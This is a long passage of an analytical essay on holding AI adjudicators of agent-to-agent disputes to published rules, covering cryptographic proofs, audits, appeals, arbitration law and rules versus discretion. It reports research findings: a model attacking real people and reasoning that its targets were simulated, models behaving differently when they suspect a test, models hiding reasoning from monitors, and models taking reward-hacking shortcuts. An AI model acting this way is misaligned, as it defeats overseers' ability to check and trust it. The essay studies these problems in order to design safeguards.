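Checking only samples of the computation costs far less. In a comparison on Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the model's computation, against 388 seconds for an older system that proves all of it. Song's FlashProve-Next also samples, and works with models as companies actually run them. If a share *σ* of the computation is wrong and the proof checks *k* random parts, it catches the fault with probability

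*1 − (1 − σ)^k*.

If half the computation is wrong, ten checks catch it 99.9 per cent of the time. Song uses many more, because a dishonest operator can keep retrying until a bad proof passes. This is a sensible defence against an operator who substitutes a cheaper model, since that makes nearly all of the computation wrong. But at Song's default settings, an operator may replace just under half the tokens of a reply and still pass, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from its guarantee. Changing a single "buyer" to "seller" in a ruling can send the whole 40 dollars to the other party, so an adjudicator needs a proof that covers every token.

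Song's system also commits the operator to its hidden prompts without revealing them. This helps a company protect its trade secrets, but it could leave a seller in a dispute with rigorous proof that the operator applied the same secret preference for buyers in every case. To avoid this, the operator would have to open the commitment and publish the prompt before the deal.

### The evidence that reached the model

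Logs, attestations and proofs can all cover the evidence, because it is part of the model's input. The seller's agent can hash the file on delivery and have the escrow contract record the hash. If the buyer later submits a copy with extra duplicates, its hash will differ from the recorded one.

The log has to show what the model received, which may be less than what the parties uploaded. In Im's study, one reviewing model received only the first 800 characters of a record. A proof of its computation would still have been valid, because the model did compute its rejection from the shortened text. Each party should therefore be able to compare the logged input with its own submission.

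These checks don't establish that the evidence is true. Song excludes the question of whether information from outside tools is true, and any proof of a model's computation has the same limit. If an adjudicator consults a website to find out whether a bakery is still in business, the proof can show which words the model received, but someone still has to check with the bakery that they are true.

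### Why the written reasons are not enough

Once the auditor knows the terms, the model, the prompt and the evidence, they would naturally look for the cause of the ruling in the adjudicator's explanation, or in the longer reasoning many models write before they answer. Both are worth reading because they may contain claims that can be checked. If the adjudicator writes that records 412 and 9,015 share a customer number, anyone can check those records. If it misstates a fact or cites a term that does not exist, the auditor can see at once that the ruling is bad.

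Sound reasons are weaker evidence, since they may have played no part in the decision, as with the human judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal. A recent investigation found something similar in AI models. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A contract dispute is a very different setting, but when an auditor questions an adjudicator about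 a ruling, its answer may likewise not match what it does when deciding.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, even when they would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

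This kind of mathematical ability may not carry over directly to contracts. Still, a dispute over 300 duplicates is short, and a capable model could plausibly choose a winner before it starts writing its explanation. An operator could also instruct it to favor buyers and never mention doing so.

### Changing one feature of the case

An auditor can get around the explanation by treating the adjudicator as the subject of an experiment. The auditor takes a real case, changes one feature, and runs it again. The reversed-rule test is one version, and rewording tests are another. Starting from the dataset dispute under the repaired terms, with the student's unpaid rent in the seller's submission, an audit might look like this:

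| Change | What a bound adjudicator does |
|---|---|
| Repeated customer numbers now count as valid | Pays the seller |
| The file contains 10,000 distinct records | Pays the seller |
| The student and the rent disappear | Still refunds the buyer |
| The two principals swap names | Still refunds the buyer |
| A hidden line in the prompt favours sellers | Still refunds the buyer |

The auditor needs to run each version several times. Suppose the adjudicator wrongly pays the seller 5 per cent of the time when the rent is absent and 30 per cent of the time when it is present. If the auditor ran each version only once, both runs would end in a refund about two times in three (0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665), and the auditor would miss this serious bias.

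The experiment tests only the features that someone thought to change. If the adjudicator favours one large trading firm, swapping the names of two other parties will not reveal it. The result also means little unless the auditor tested the same model that decides real cases. Pogorelec notes that outside evaluators of AI currently cannot confirm this, and a proof of computation would let them do so.

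Someone must also pay for the audit and be free to publish it. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026) quotes the law professor Daniel Ho on how little is known about what errors legal AI systems make and how likely they are. Ho and colleagues attribute this partly to who does the testing and what incentives they have. They suggest that a public body run the tests if there is enough money, possibly the US standards institute NIST, which already tests facial recognition. If there isn't, they would focus testing where the information would help most. For disputes between agents, that probably means cases where the terms are harsh and the losing side is sympathetic.

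### How many rulings to check

An auditor who cannot check every ruling can draw a random sample and redo each case under the published rules. If the adjudicator departs from the rules in a share *p* of its rulings, the chance of finding no departure among *n* of them is

*(1 − p)^n*.

If 1 per cent of rulings depart from the published rules, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no departures is 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 per cent. An auditor who finds no departures in 300 rulings can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At that confidence level, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so a bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 rulings with no departures.

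The result applies to cases like those in the sample, and most of those are easy. If the rule and the adjudicator's own preference conflict in only 5 per cent of disputes, a random sample of 300 rulings will contain about 15 conflicts. Even if the auditor finds no departures in those 15, the adjudicator could still be breaking the rule in up to 18 per cent of such conflicts. To lower that bound to 1 per cent, the auditor needs about 300 conflicts, which means drawing some 6,000 rulings at random or selecting the conflicts deliberately.

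If the auditor overlooks half of all departures, a clean sample of 300 rulings supports an upper bound of only about 2 per cent on the departure rate. The auditor also has to restart the count when the operator changes the model or the prompt, because the old rulings came from a different adjudicator.

### Adjudicators that suspect a test

Past rulings have a major advantage as a sample because the adjudicator made them in real disputes, whereas an altered case is a test, which the model may recognise. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes work in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

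A model's suspicion that it is being tested does harm if it changes the model's behaviour, and a small experiment suggests that it sometimes does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task with a tempting shortcut, which Claude Fable 5.2 took 34 per cent of the time. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark reduced the rate to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days with one environment and calls it very tentative.

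Anthropic has evidence from Mythos 5.2's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of the model's behavioural tests, and in 43 per cent of them the readings linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

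An adjudicator might therefore enforce a harsh deadline when it suspects an audit and soften it without saying so otherwise. Auditors could make their cases harder to recognise by building them from real disputes and sending them through the ordinary channel. They could even stage a deal between two agents of their own, with a real file and 40 real dollars in escrow. They could also copy peralice's method and add a line announcing an audit to half the cases. If the rulings in that half follow the published rules more faithfully, the adjudicator's test results overstate how faithfully it applies them when it doesn't suspect an audit.

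### Looking inside the model

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell which rules a model applied by reading its internal activity, a method that would bypass both the written reasons and the staged cases. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of explaining neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that translate internal activity into words have done better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

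One such tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that works largely by discarding the parts of the data that give poor readings. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

If a tool of this kind showed the concepts "student" and "unfair" while the adjudicator was ruling on the dataset, that would not prove that the adjudicator had departed from the rules. A bound adjudicator may notice the unpaid rent, as a conscientious human judge would, and then leave it out of the decision. To see whether the rent changed the ruling, the auditor would have to remove any mention of it and run the case again. For now, internal readings are therefore most useful for choosing which rulings to rerun, and they require access to the model that only its operator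 can give.

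## How a party can challenge a ruling

Suppose the adjudicator in the dataset dispute paid the seller 40 dollars even though 300 records repeat a customer number. An auditor can recount the file and report the error, but the seller will still have the buyer's money. The fifth condition for being bound is that someone replaces such a ruling. Contestability lets a party challenge a ruling and have it changed if it was wrong.

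An explanation from the adjudicator that it overlooked the term about customer numbers would help the buyer write a challenge, but it would not change the result. A fresh hearing could change the result, though not necessarily for the better. Suppose an adjudicator decides a case correctly 90 per cent of the time, and all its errors come from random variation between runs. If the loser always demands a second hearing before the same adjudicator, and the second ruling stands, the final ruling is still correct 90 per cent of the time, and the parties have paid for two hearings. A challenge points the reviewer to a particular error, in this case that the ruling counted records the terms exclude. The ruling stands unless the reviewer finds that error.

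For a challenge to work, a party needs six things:

1. Notice of the ruling, early enough to act on it.
2. Reasons tied to a rule. "The seller performed adequately" gives the buyer nothing to dispute, but "record 9,015 is valid under the first term" does.
3. Standing, which is the right to bring the challenge.
4. A different decision-maker. A model that misread a term will probably misread it again, and so may a larger panel of similar models, which is what GenLayer offers on appeal.
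5. A time limit, so that the winner can eventually spend the money.
6. A remedy. The reviewer must be able to redirect the payment, which is much easier while the money is still in escrow.

A basic ERC-8183 job provides hardly any of this, since the evaluator need not give a reason and its rejection is final.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator is further along. It was trained on the association's own construction awards and opened in November 2025 for construction disputes only, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It now also takes commercial cases, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, if there are only two parties, documents are the only evidence, and both sides opt in.

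The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February. The parties file their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises these filings, and each party can comment on the summaries. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the final version.

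If the AI's summary left out the buyer's list of repeated customer numbers, the buyer could point this out before anyone ruled. This protects the parties from a decision-maker that lacks a necessary fact, like the reviewing model in Im's study that saw only part of a record. It doesn't protect them from a misreading of the terms, because they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the AI decides that "unknown" does not count as filling in a telephone field, the seller first learns this from the signed award.

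Either party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct an award, but only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator could correct a refund mistakenly written as 400 dollars instead of 40, but could not reconsider what "filled in" means.

Most of the protection against misreadings therefore depends on the human arbitrator. The association assures parties on its website that a human always decides the case. Under its rules, though, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the human then reviews, revises as needed and validates. The human must act diligently and in good faith, but the rules don't specify how much of the original file the arbitrator has to read, so one who only skims a persuasive draft could sign the same award as one who works through the records.

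A party that suspects the second would struggle to prove it. By accepting the rules, it agrees not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in court. It can request copies of case documents, but the association decides which are privileged or confidential.

Parties can object to the human arbitrator for bias, lack of independence or lack of diligence, and the association will then remove that person. The rules have no such procedure for the AI. They also have the AI select the human arbitrator, and any replacement, from the association's roster, so the system that writes the draft chooses the person who checks it. That person may be independent, but a random draw would be easier to defend.

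The rules also give the parties no right to see the prompts that instruct the AI. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, one sentence in the prompt determined whether models followed the law or their sense of justice. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes carefully engineered prompts and models restricted to defined collections of sources. The association or the arbitrator may also "direct the AI as needed" during a case.

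Even the procedure can change after the parties make their deal, because the rules that apply are those in force when someone files the case. This might change the chances of correcting a misreading of the deal, even though its terms stay the same.

### Keeping the record and the ruling

Stone's Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, the September 2026 draft that sends small disputes to AI panels, allows an appeal on the merits. It is one author's proposal, not an adopted standard, but it describes the mechanics in some detail.

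During a deal, software keeps a signed log of what the seller's agent did. If a dispute follows, the panel issues its ruling as a separate signed record and leaves the log unchanged. The ruling contains the log's hash and an instruction to pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money. The payment software follows the most recent valid ruling attached to the log, so a ruling on appeal overrides the first one. The log and both rulings are kept.

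Keeping earlier rulings on record after an appeal lets auditors find errors and count how often appeals succeed. If the first panel orders payment to the seller for the dataset and the second orders a refund, an auditor can compare both rulings with the original evidence.

Stone also defines a check that anyone can run on a ruling to work out who should receive the money. It tests whether the records are intact, whether the arbitrator was authorised at the time of signing, and whether the instruction has a valid form. A ruling that declared 9,700 records to be 10,000 would still pass, and only an appeal can correct that error.

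For deals of up to 1,000 dollars, a party has 12 hours to appeal. Five arbitrators from a different part of the pool then decide, and their ruling is final. Stone lists no limits on the grounds for appeal, so a plain misreading of the terms should be enough. SwarmSync.AI curates the pool, so how much the new arbitrators differ from the original ones depends on its choices. Stone recommends varying the operators and model providers, but this would help less if models from different companies make the same mistakes.

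Only principals can file disputes or appeals, so an agent's report of a problem lapses after 72 hours unless its principal acts. This prevents an agent from committing its principal to unwanted fees and proceedings, but a ruling issued late on a Friday evening could become final on Saturday morning, before the principal has read it. A principal may appoint a delegate, such as a compliance team, though few people would do so for 40-dollar purchases. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a rival draft that expired in April 2026, let agents file disputes themselves. That suits small and fast deals better, but a badly designed agent could run up costs by contesting everything.

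The September draft also contains a conflict that a losing party could exploit. In its parameter table, the buyer gets a refund if the arbitrators miss their deadline, but the accompanying text recommends holding the money and appointing another panel. The parties would be wise to agree in advance on what happens after a missed deadline, as the text allows.

### What American courts will correct

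In the United States, a court generally will not correct an arbitrator's misreading for a party that has no right of appeal. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set an award aside for corruption or fraud, evident partiality, or serious misconduct in the proceedings, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. It can also correct an obvious miscalculation. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Act's grounds for setting aside or correcting an award are the only ones and that parties cannot add to them by contract. A clause in the dataset terms allowing a court to correct any misapplication of them would therefore have no effect under the federal Act, although California's arbitration law permits such clauses.

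The closest ground for challenging a departure from published rules is that the arbitrators exceeded their powers. The Supreme Court set aside an award on this ground in *Stolt-Nielsen v. AnimalFeeds* (2010) because the arbitrators had imposed their own view of good policy. It rejected a challenge on the same ground in *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013) because the arbitrator had at least arguably interpreted the contract, whether or not the interpretation was right.

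In principle, the courts distinguish an adjudicator that replaces the rules with its own preferences from one that tries to apply the rules and gets them wrong. This distinction is close to the third condition for being bound. In practice, a court will mostly rely on the award itself to decide which happened. A model biased toward buyers can easily write two paragraphs on the meaning of "valid" before ordering a refund, which would make the award look like an interpretation. A reversed-rule test might show that the model orders a refund whatever the terms provide, but it is far from clear that a court would accept such a test as proof.

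Some federal courts also set aside awards for "manifest disregard" of the law, meaning that the arbitrator knew the rule and chose to ignore it. Others believe that *Hall Street* eliminated this ground. It is also unsettled whether a ruling made by an AI system alone counts as an arbitration award.

Escrow weakens the loser's position further. After an ordinary arbitration, a loser who thinks the award is wrong can refuse to pay, and the winner has to go to court to enforce it. With escrow, the contract pays the winner straight away, and the loser has to bring the lawsuit.

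Private appeals avoid most of these limits. Parties who want errors of law reviewed can agree to an appeal before other arbitrators, and the association offers optional rules for this. For disputes between agents, the deal itself will usually have to include the right to have a misreading corrected.

### An award with invented authorities

In April 2026, a Quebec Superior Court judge set aside an arbitrator's award because of how the arbitrator had used AI (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported case of its kind.

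A company that runs a care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for 23 months in which it said it had kept places available without pay. Its agreement with the health authority required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the company did not give notice until August 2024, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late. The agreement also prohibited the arbitrator from omitting, modifying or adding to its provisions, and a contract's wording alone can do little more than that to bind an adjudicator.

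The company and its trade association challenged the award on two grounds. They first argued that the 90-day limit was unlawful because Quebec law does not let parties change the statutory limitation period by agreement. The judge rejected this argument because an error of law is not a ground for setting aside an award, even if the ruling is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". It also did not matter that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. In any case, Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that required notice within 120 days.

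The second argument succeeded. The only legal authorities the arbitrator had relied on were an article that nobody could find, and three court decisions and an arbitration award that did not exist. The judge had no direct evidence of how the award was written, but inferred from the citations that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to an AI tool and failed to check the result.

The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to a decision he made himself. The judge concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome, because the invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. The Quebec Superior Court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it left open the possibility that an award could stand if the AI's role had been minor.

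The award that the judge set aside may well have reached the result the agreement required, because the notice was more than two years late. The next arbitrator could dismiss the claim again, this time citing real authorities. If a careful human arbitrator had misread the 90-day limit and allowed the claim, the health authority would probably have had no remedy. The court protected the parties' choice of who decides, and it protected the rules that person had to apply only indirectly.

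The evidence that decided the case may also become rare. An arbitrator who signs a well-sourced AI draft without reading it leaves no sign as obvious as an invented citation. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such a sign.

The judge's reasoning would apply differently to the AI Arbitrator, whose users agree in advance that an AI will draft the award. Using AI could not by itself breach the agreed procedure, but a human arbitrator who signed without reviewing the draft would breach it. The same reasoning might help parties who choose an AI adjudicator with no human involved. If they named one model and the platform used another, they could argue that they did not get the decision-maker they agreed on.

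### The European Union's AI Act

European law puts duties on the people who build and run AI adjudicators, whether or not a party challenges a ruling. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to the facts of a case. The Act also classifies similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The classification excludes tools that only do administrative work, such as scheduling hearings.

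A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make it keep logs automatically, and meet standards of accuracy and security. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by disregarding or reversing its output. An organisation that uses the system must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. The AI Arbitrator's procedure fits these requirements fairly well because a human can rewrite the draft. A panel of models that releases money from escrow before any person has looked at the case would have more trouble meeting them.

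These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

When they do apply, they will make challenges easier to prepare but won't guarantee a remedy. Logs and documentation would help a losing party learn what the adjudicator received. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A seller who loses 40 dollars over duplicate records may not qualify. Anyone can complain to a supervising authority about a breach of the Act, and the authority can act against the company, but the Act does not make it an appeal court for individual rulings.

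### Objecting to the model

Parties to an arbitration can normally object to an arbitrator with a stake in the outcome. The choice of AI model can favour one side even though the model itself has no such stake. In the Lemon experiment, customers won more than four times as often with one model as with another. A customer with one complaint cannot discover such differences, but a company that handles thousands can, and it can then write the more favourable model into its contracts.

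The Kleros team proposes disclosure, a right to object and lists of approved models. Kotecha's draft includes a public registry that could support all three. The registry's sample entry for an AI arbitrator lists the model, its version and the results of a bias audit. The draft also recommends letting parties challenge an assignment on grounds of bias. The sample audit covers only gender, organisation size and claim size, so it would not reveal that a model tends to favour sellers over buyers or softens harsh terms.

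The two sides could choose a model from an approved list by each striking the ones they object to, a method that arbitration bodies already use to choose human arbitrators. Suppose a list has five models, under which customers would have won 3, 6, 9, 12 and 14 per cent of past cases. The company strikes the two models that are best for customers, the customer strikes the two that are worst, and the model at 9 per cent remains. This works only if both sides know the figures, so the platform would have to publish them.

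However, the middle model may not be the most faithful one. If the published rules favour the company in 97 per cent of those cases, the model at 3 per cent may be the only one that applies them correctly, and the strikes would remove it. A platform should therefore first run a reversed-rule test on its own terms, exclude the models that fail, and let the parties strike from the rest.

A party should normally object to a model before the ruling. Otherwise, every losing party has a reason to look for a flaw in the model. An exception makes sense for evidence that the party could not have obtained in time, such as a log showing that the platform used a different version of the model from the one it had disclosed.

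### Paying to review a 40-dollar ruling

Filing a claim with the AI Arbitrator costs 2,500 dollars, more than 60 times the price of the dataset. If both sides use all the time they have, the process takes about nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. These terms may suit a construction company, but nobody would accept them to recover 40 dollars. Combining 63 such disputes would cover the fee, but the American Arbitration Association accepts only two-party cases on the platform, so 63 sellers could not file together.

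Stone's fees are closer to the right scale. An appeal costs one and a half times the original rate, which comes to 6 dollars for the dataset. Suppose the seller has lost, and that a successful appellant gets the fee back. If *q* is the chance that an appeal succeeds, the seller gains on average by appealing when

*40 × q > 6 × (1 − q)*,

which is true for any *q* above 13 per cent. Sellers with a reasonable case would appeal, and most hopeless appeals would not be worth the fee. For a 30-cent purchase, even a one-dollar fee would require a 77 per cent chance of success, before counting the value of anyone's time.

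The platform could instead pay for reviews out of a small charge on every deal. Suppose it handles 10,000 deals at 40 dollars each, 100 end in a ruling, and the losers challenge 20 of those. If a human review costs 50 dollars, the total is 1,000 dollars, or 10 cents per deal. Buyers and sellers might accept that on a 40-dollar purchase. On a 30-cent purchase, the charge would be a third of the price, so the smallest deals probably need rules that a program can apply, with humans reviewing only the program.

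A charge on every deal also makes it matter less who can afford to complain. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that parties who are often in court can choose which cases to fight based on the rules those cases would produce. A firm that sells 500 datasets a month would gladly spend more than 40 dollars to correct a reading of "filled in" that hurts it, but a student who sells one dataset would not. If only the losing party pays for review, review will mostly correct the misreadings that hurt large traders.

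One review can also correct many rulings. If 200 deals used the same template and the adjudicator misread "filled in" each time, a single 50-dollar review could establish the correct reading for 25 cents per ruling. The platform would then search its logs for the other 199 rulings and correct those too. Stone's draft would make the search easy, because it indexes rulings by template and type of claim, but it has no procedure for reopening them. Without one, the seller who appealed would get 40 dollars back, while the other 199 sellers would each have to notice the error within 12 hours of their own ruling.

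## When following the rule gives a bad result

A party can challenge a ruling that misapplied the rules, but that doesn't help if the adjudicator applied them correctly and the result is still bad. Under the repaired terms, a record is valid if every field in the schema is filled in and no earlier record has the same customer number. Suppose a seller's agent has 9,700 genuine records and needs 10,000. It copies 300 of them, gives each copy a new customer number and changes a few letters in the names. All 10,000 records now meet the definition, so the seller gets 40 dollars. The seller would have got nothing if the agent had left the copies unchanged.

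The same definition can hurt an honest seller. Two separate shops in a bakery chain may share a customer number. If a genuine file of exactly 10,000 records contains one such pair, the count is 9,999 and the buyer gets a full refund. In Schauer's terms, the ban on repeated customer numbers is under-inclusive because it misses the disguised copies, and over-inclusive because it excludes a bakery the buyer wanted.

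An adjudicator with the power to depart from the definition could refund the buyer of the padded file and pay the seller of the honest one, but it would have the same power in every other dispute.

### Why the parties may still want the rule

The honest seller could have avoided its loss if, before delivery, its agent had run the definition on the file, found the shared number and added one more record. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber takes this ability to check outcomes in advance to its limit, imagining a new country that lets a language model called Judge.AI decide all its cases. Citizens can describe something they plan to do and learn whether it is legal, and the model will give the same answer if someone later prosecutes them. Kieffaber, who also co-wrote the paper promoting the arbitration service Arbitrus.ai, argues that anyone who wants judges to apply the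 text of the law must regard this as a utopia.

Kieffaber asks readers to assume that the system works. That is a strong assumption, because models' answers can change with the wording of a question. But a marketplace could offer something similar by letting a seller's agent submit its file at 11:50 and get a binding answer on whether the file passes. An adjudicator with a general power to depart from the rules could not give that answer, because it would not yet have heard the buyer's arguments for an exception.

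Rules also limit the adjudicator's power. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, imagined an institution called "telishment", in which officials may secretly frame an innocent person during a crime wave if they think it would benefit society. A single case might seem to do more good than harm, but a standing power to frame people looks much worse, because nobody could check how the officials used it and people would never know whether a convict had done anything wrong. Rawls compares it to a price system in which buyers learn the price only after they have agreed to buy. Overriding a contract term is far milder than framing someone, but a seller could still be unsure whether it lost because it had broken a term or because the adjudicator preferred the buyer.

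Another argument for following the rule is that it treats like cases alike. If two sellers deliver identical files with 300 undisguised duplicates and only one mentions unpaid rent, the definition gives both the same result. Under case-by-case judgment, the better story might win, and agents that write thousands of pleas would learn which stories work. But the rule also treats some unlike cases alike, such as a careless copy and a second bakery, although only the bakery is useful to the buyer.

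### A promise that lapses when breaking it looks better

An adjudicator can do harm even if it departs from a rule only when that is the best ruling available at the time. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed how this happens to governments that know the effects of their policies and have the right goals. In one of their examples, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once houses are there, though, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government has to pay for the dams. If the government could have committed itself to never building dams there, people would have stayed away.

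Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would have less reason to invent anything. In both examples, the government overlooks part of what its policy does:

*total effect of a policy = its effect from now on + its effect on what people did earlier because they expected it*.

By the time the government decides, people have already acted, so it treats their actions as fixed and considers only the future effects of its decision.

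The 12:00 deadline could fail in the same way. Suppose delivering on time costs the seller an extra dollar, late delivery costs the buyer five dollars, and the escrow contract cannot split the 40-dollar payment. When a file arrives late, an adjudicator looking for the best outcome may decide that losing 40 dollars is too harsh for a five-dollar harm, and pay the seller. Sellers' agents that expect this ruling will not spend the extra dollar, so buyers lose five dollars on each deal to save sellers one. If the adjudicator reliably enforced the deadline, most files would arrive on time and it would seldom have to withhold payment. Promising to enforce the deadline except when leniency looks better would not get files delivered on time, because leniency will look better almost every time a file is late.

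This argument is strongest against leniency that agents can foresee and exploit, and it doesn't count against every departure from the rule. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that the problem arises only when people act on what they expect the policy to be and their actions affect others. If an outage that nobody could have foreseen stops all deliveries at 11:55, excusing the delay will not make the next seller careless.

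Stokey adds that a decision-maker with discretion may keep its promises to protect its reputation, provided people can see what it does. If a central bank breaks a promise to hold its exchange rate steady, everyone can see that immediately. If it promises to limit the growth of the money supply, people may have to infer what it did from inflation, which also changes for other reasons. Similarly, traders can see from a ledger's timestamps whether an adjudicator enforced "by 12:00", but they would struggle to tell whether it applied "within a reasonable time" honestly.

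Simple rules can also protect people from bad decision-makers. In Stokey's model, far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. If short-sighted ones are common enough, a simple rule is worthwhile because it restrains them a great deal and the far-sighted ones only slightly. A platform that replaces its AI model every few months has a similar problem, since it cannot be sure that the next version will use discretion as well as the current one.

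### Agents that look for loopholes

Predictable rules help honest sellers plan, but they also make cheating easier. When a program defines "valid", a seller's agent can test padded files on it for almost nothing. Suppose each worthless file has one chance in a thousand of passing. Someone who tries 20 by hand has about a 2 per cent chance of finding one that passes, while an agent that tries 10,000 is practically certain to find one. The binding answer at 11:50 would further reduce the cheater's risk, because the agent would know before delivery that the file would pass.

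An agent may cheat without being told to. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut about a third of the time. A rule's drafter can close a gap only after noticing it, so a rule that worked well when people wrote the files may produce many more bad results when agents write them.

A vague standard makes this kind of search harder. If the terms required only "10,000 useful records", an agent couldn't be sure that a padded file would pass, so it might not risk submitting one. But honest sellers would face the same uncertainty.

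In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) objects more broadly to the hope of removing uncertainty from law. Markou is answering Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023), which predicts that computers will eventually resolve almost any legal question immediately and justly. Markou argues that automation only moves discretion to the people who choose the data, the thresholds and the handling of exceptions. In the dataset terms, for example, somebody chose customer numbers as the test for duplicates, and that choice decided the outcome for both the padded file and the bakery.

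The parties could at least read that choice before they dealt with each other, unlike a choice an adjudicator made afterwards. This is less reassuring when the platform writes the template and neither side can change it. Markou also values what he calls "structured friction", meaning the time, reasons and openness to argument that allow law to change when it works badly. A marketplace that made its rules permanent for the sake of certainty would lose this friction.

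Human judges sometimes bend a rule to avoid a bad result. Posner and Saran suggest that this may be a strength, reflecting judgment that AI cannot replicate. The war crimes experiment is weak support for this, because the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. Refusing to pay for 300 disguised copies is different, because the copies defeat the purpose of the deal. A power to depart from rules would be easier to defend if it covered only facts that defeat a deal's purpose.

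### Rule worship

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1956) thought it irrational to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. He considers a rule that gives the best result in 99 per cent of cases. Someone who knows, with good reason, that the present case is an exception would be guilty of "superstitious rule-worship" if they followed the rule anyway. Smart compares them to a navigator whose almanac is right 99 per cent of the time. If the navigator has calculated the ship's true position directly and the almanac disagrees, it would be foolish to steer by the almanac.

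Smart concedes that the almanac may be the better guide for a navigator who makes mistakes. On these figures, calculating directly is better only if it goes wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Smart also warns that people's calculations tend to favour themselves. Someone in an unhappy marriage, for example, will probably underestimate how much a divorce would hurt the children. An adjudicator that follows a rule can therefore be fairly accused of rule worship only if its own view of the merits is more reliable than the rule in the cases where they differ.

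A contract also differs from an almanac because sellers change their behaviour when an adjudicator ignores a deadline, while the stars do not move when a navigator ignores the almanac. Smart can count the sellers' response among the consequences of breaking the rule, but he then has to leave it out whenever nobody will find out that the rule was broken.

Smart accepts this implication. In his example, a man dying on a desert island makes a friend promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. The friend is rescued and thinks a hospital would make better use of the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not weaken anyone's faith in promises, and Smart concludes that the hospital should get the money. He admits that he would probably keep the promise himself, and that other people would be right to condemn him for breaking it. An adjudicator that reasoned this way would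 be most willing to depart from the rules when no auditor could notice, which is when the parties most need it to follow them.

Rawls had published an answer a year earlier. A promise lets others plan because the person making it gives up the option of weighing the merits again later. Someone who breaks a promise and explains only that breaking it was best on the whole has misunderstood what a promise is. A baseball player may argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but a batter cannot claim a fourth strike on the grounds that it would be best on this occasion. Rawls distinguishes the legislator, who considers the consequences of having a rule, from the judge, who applies it to what happened.

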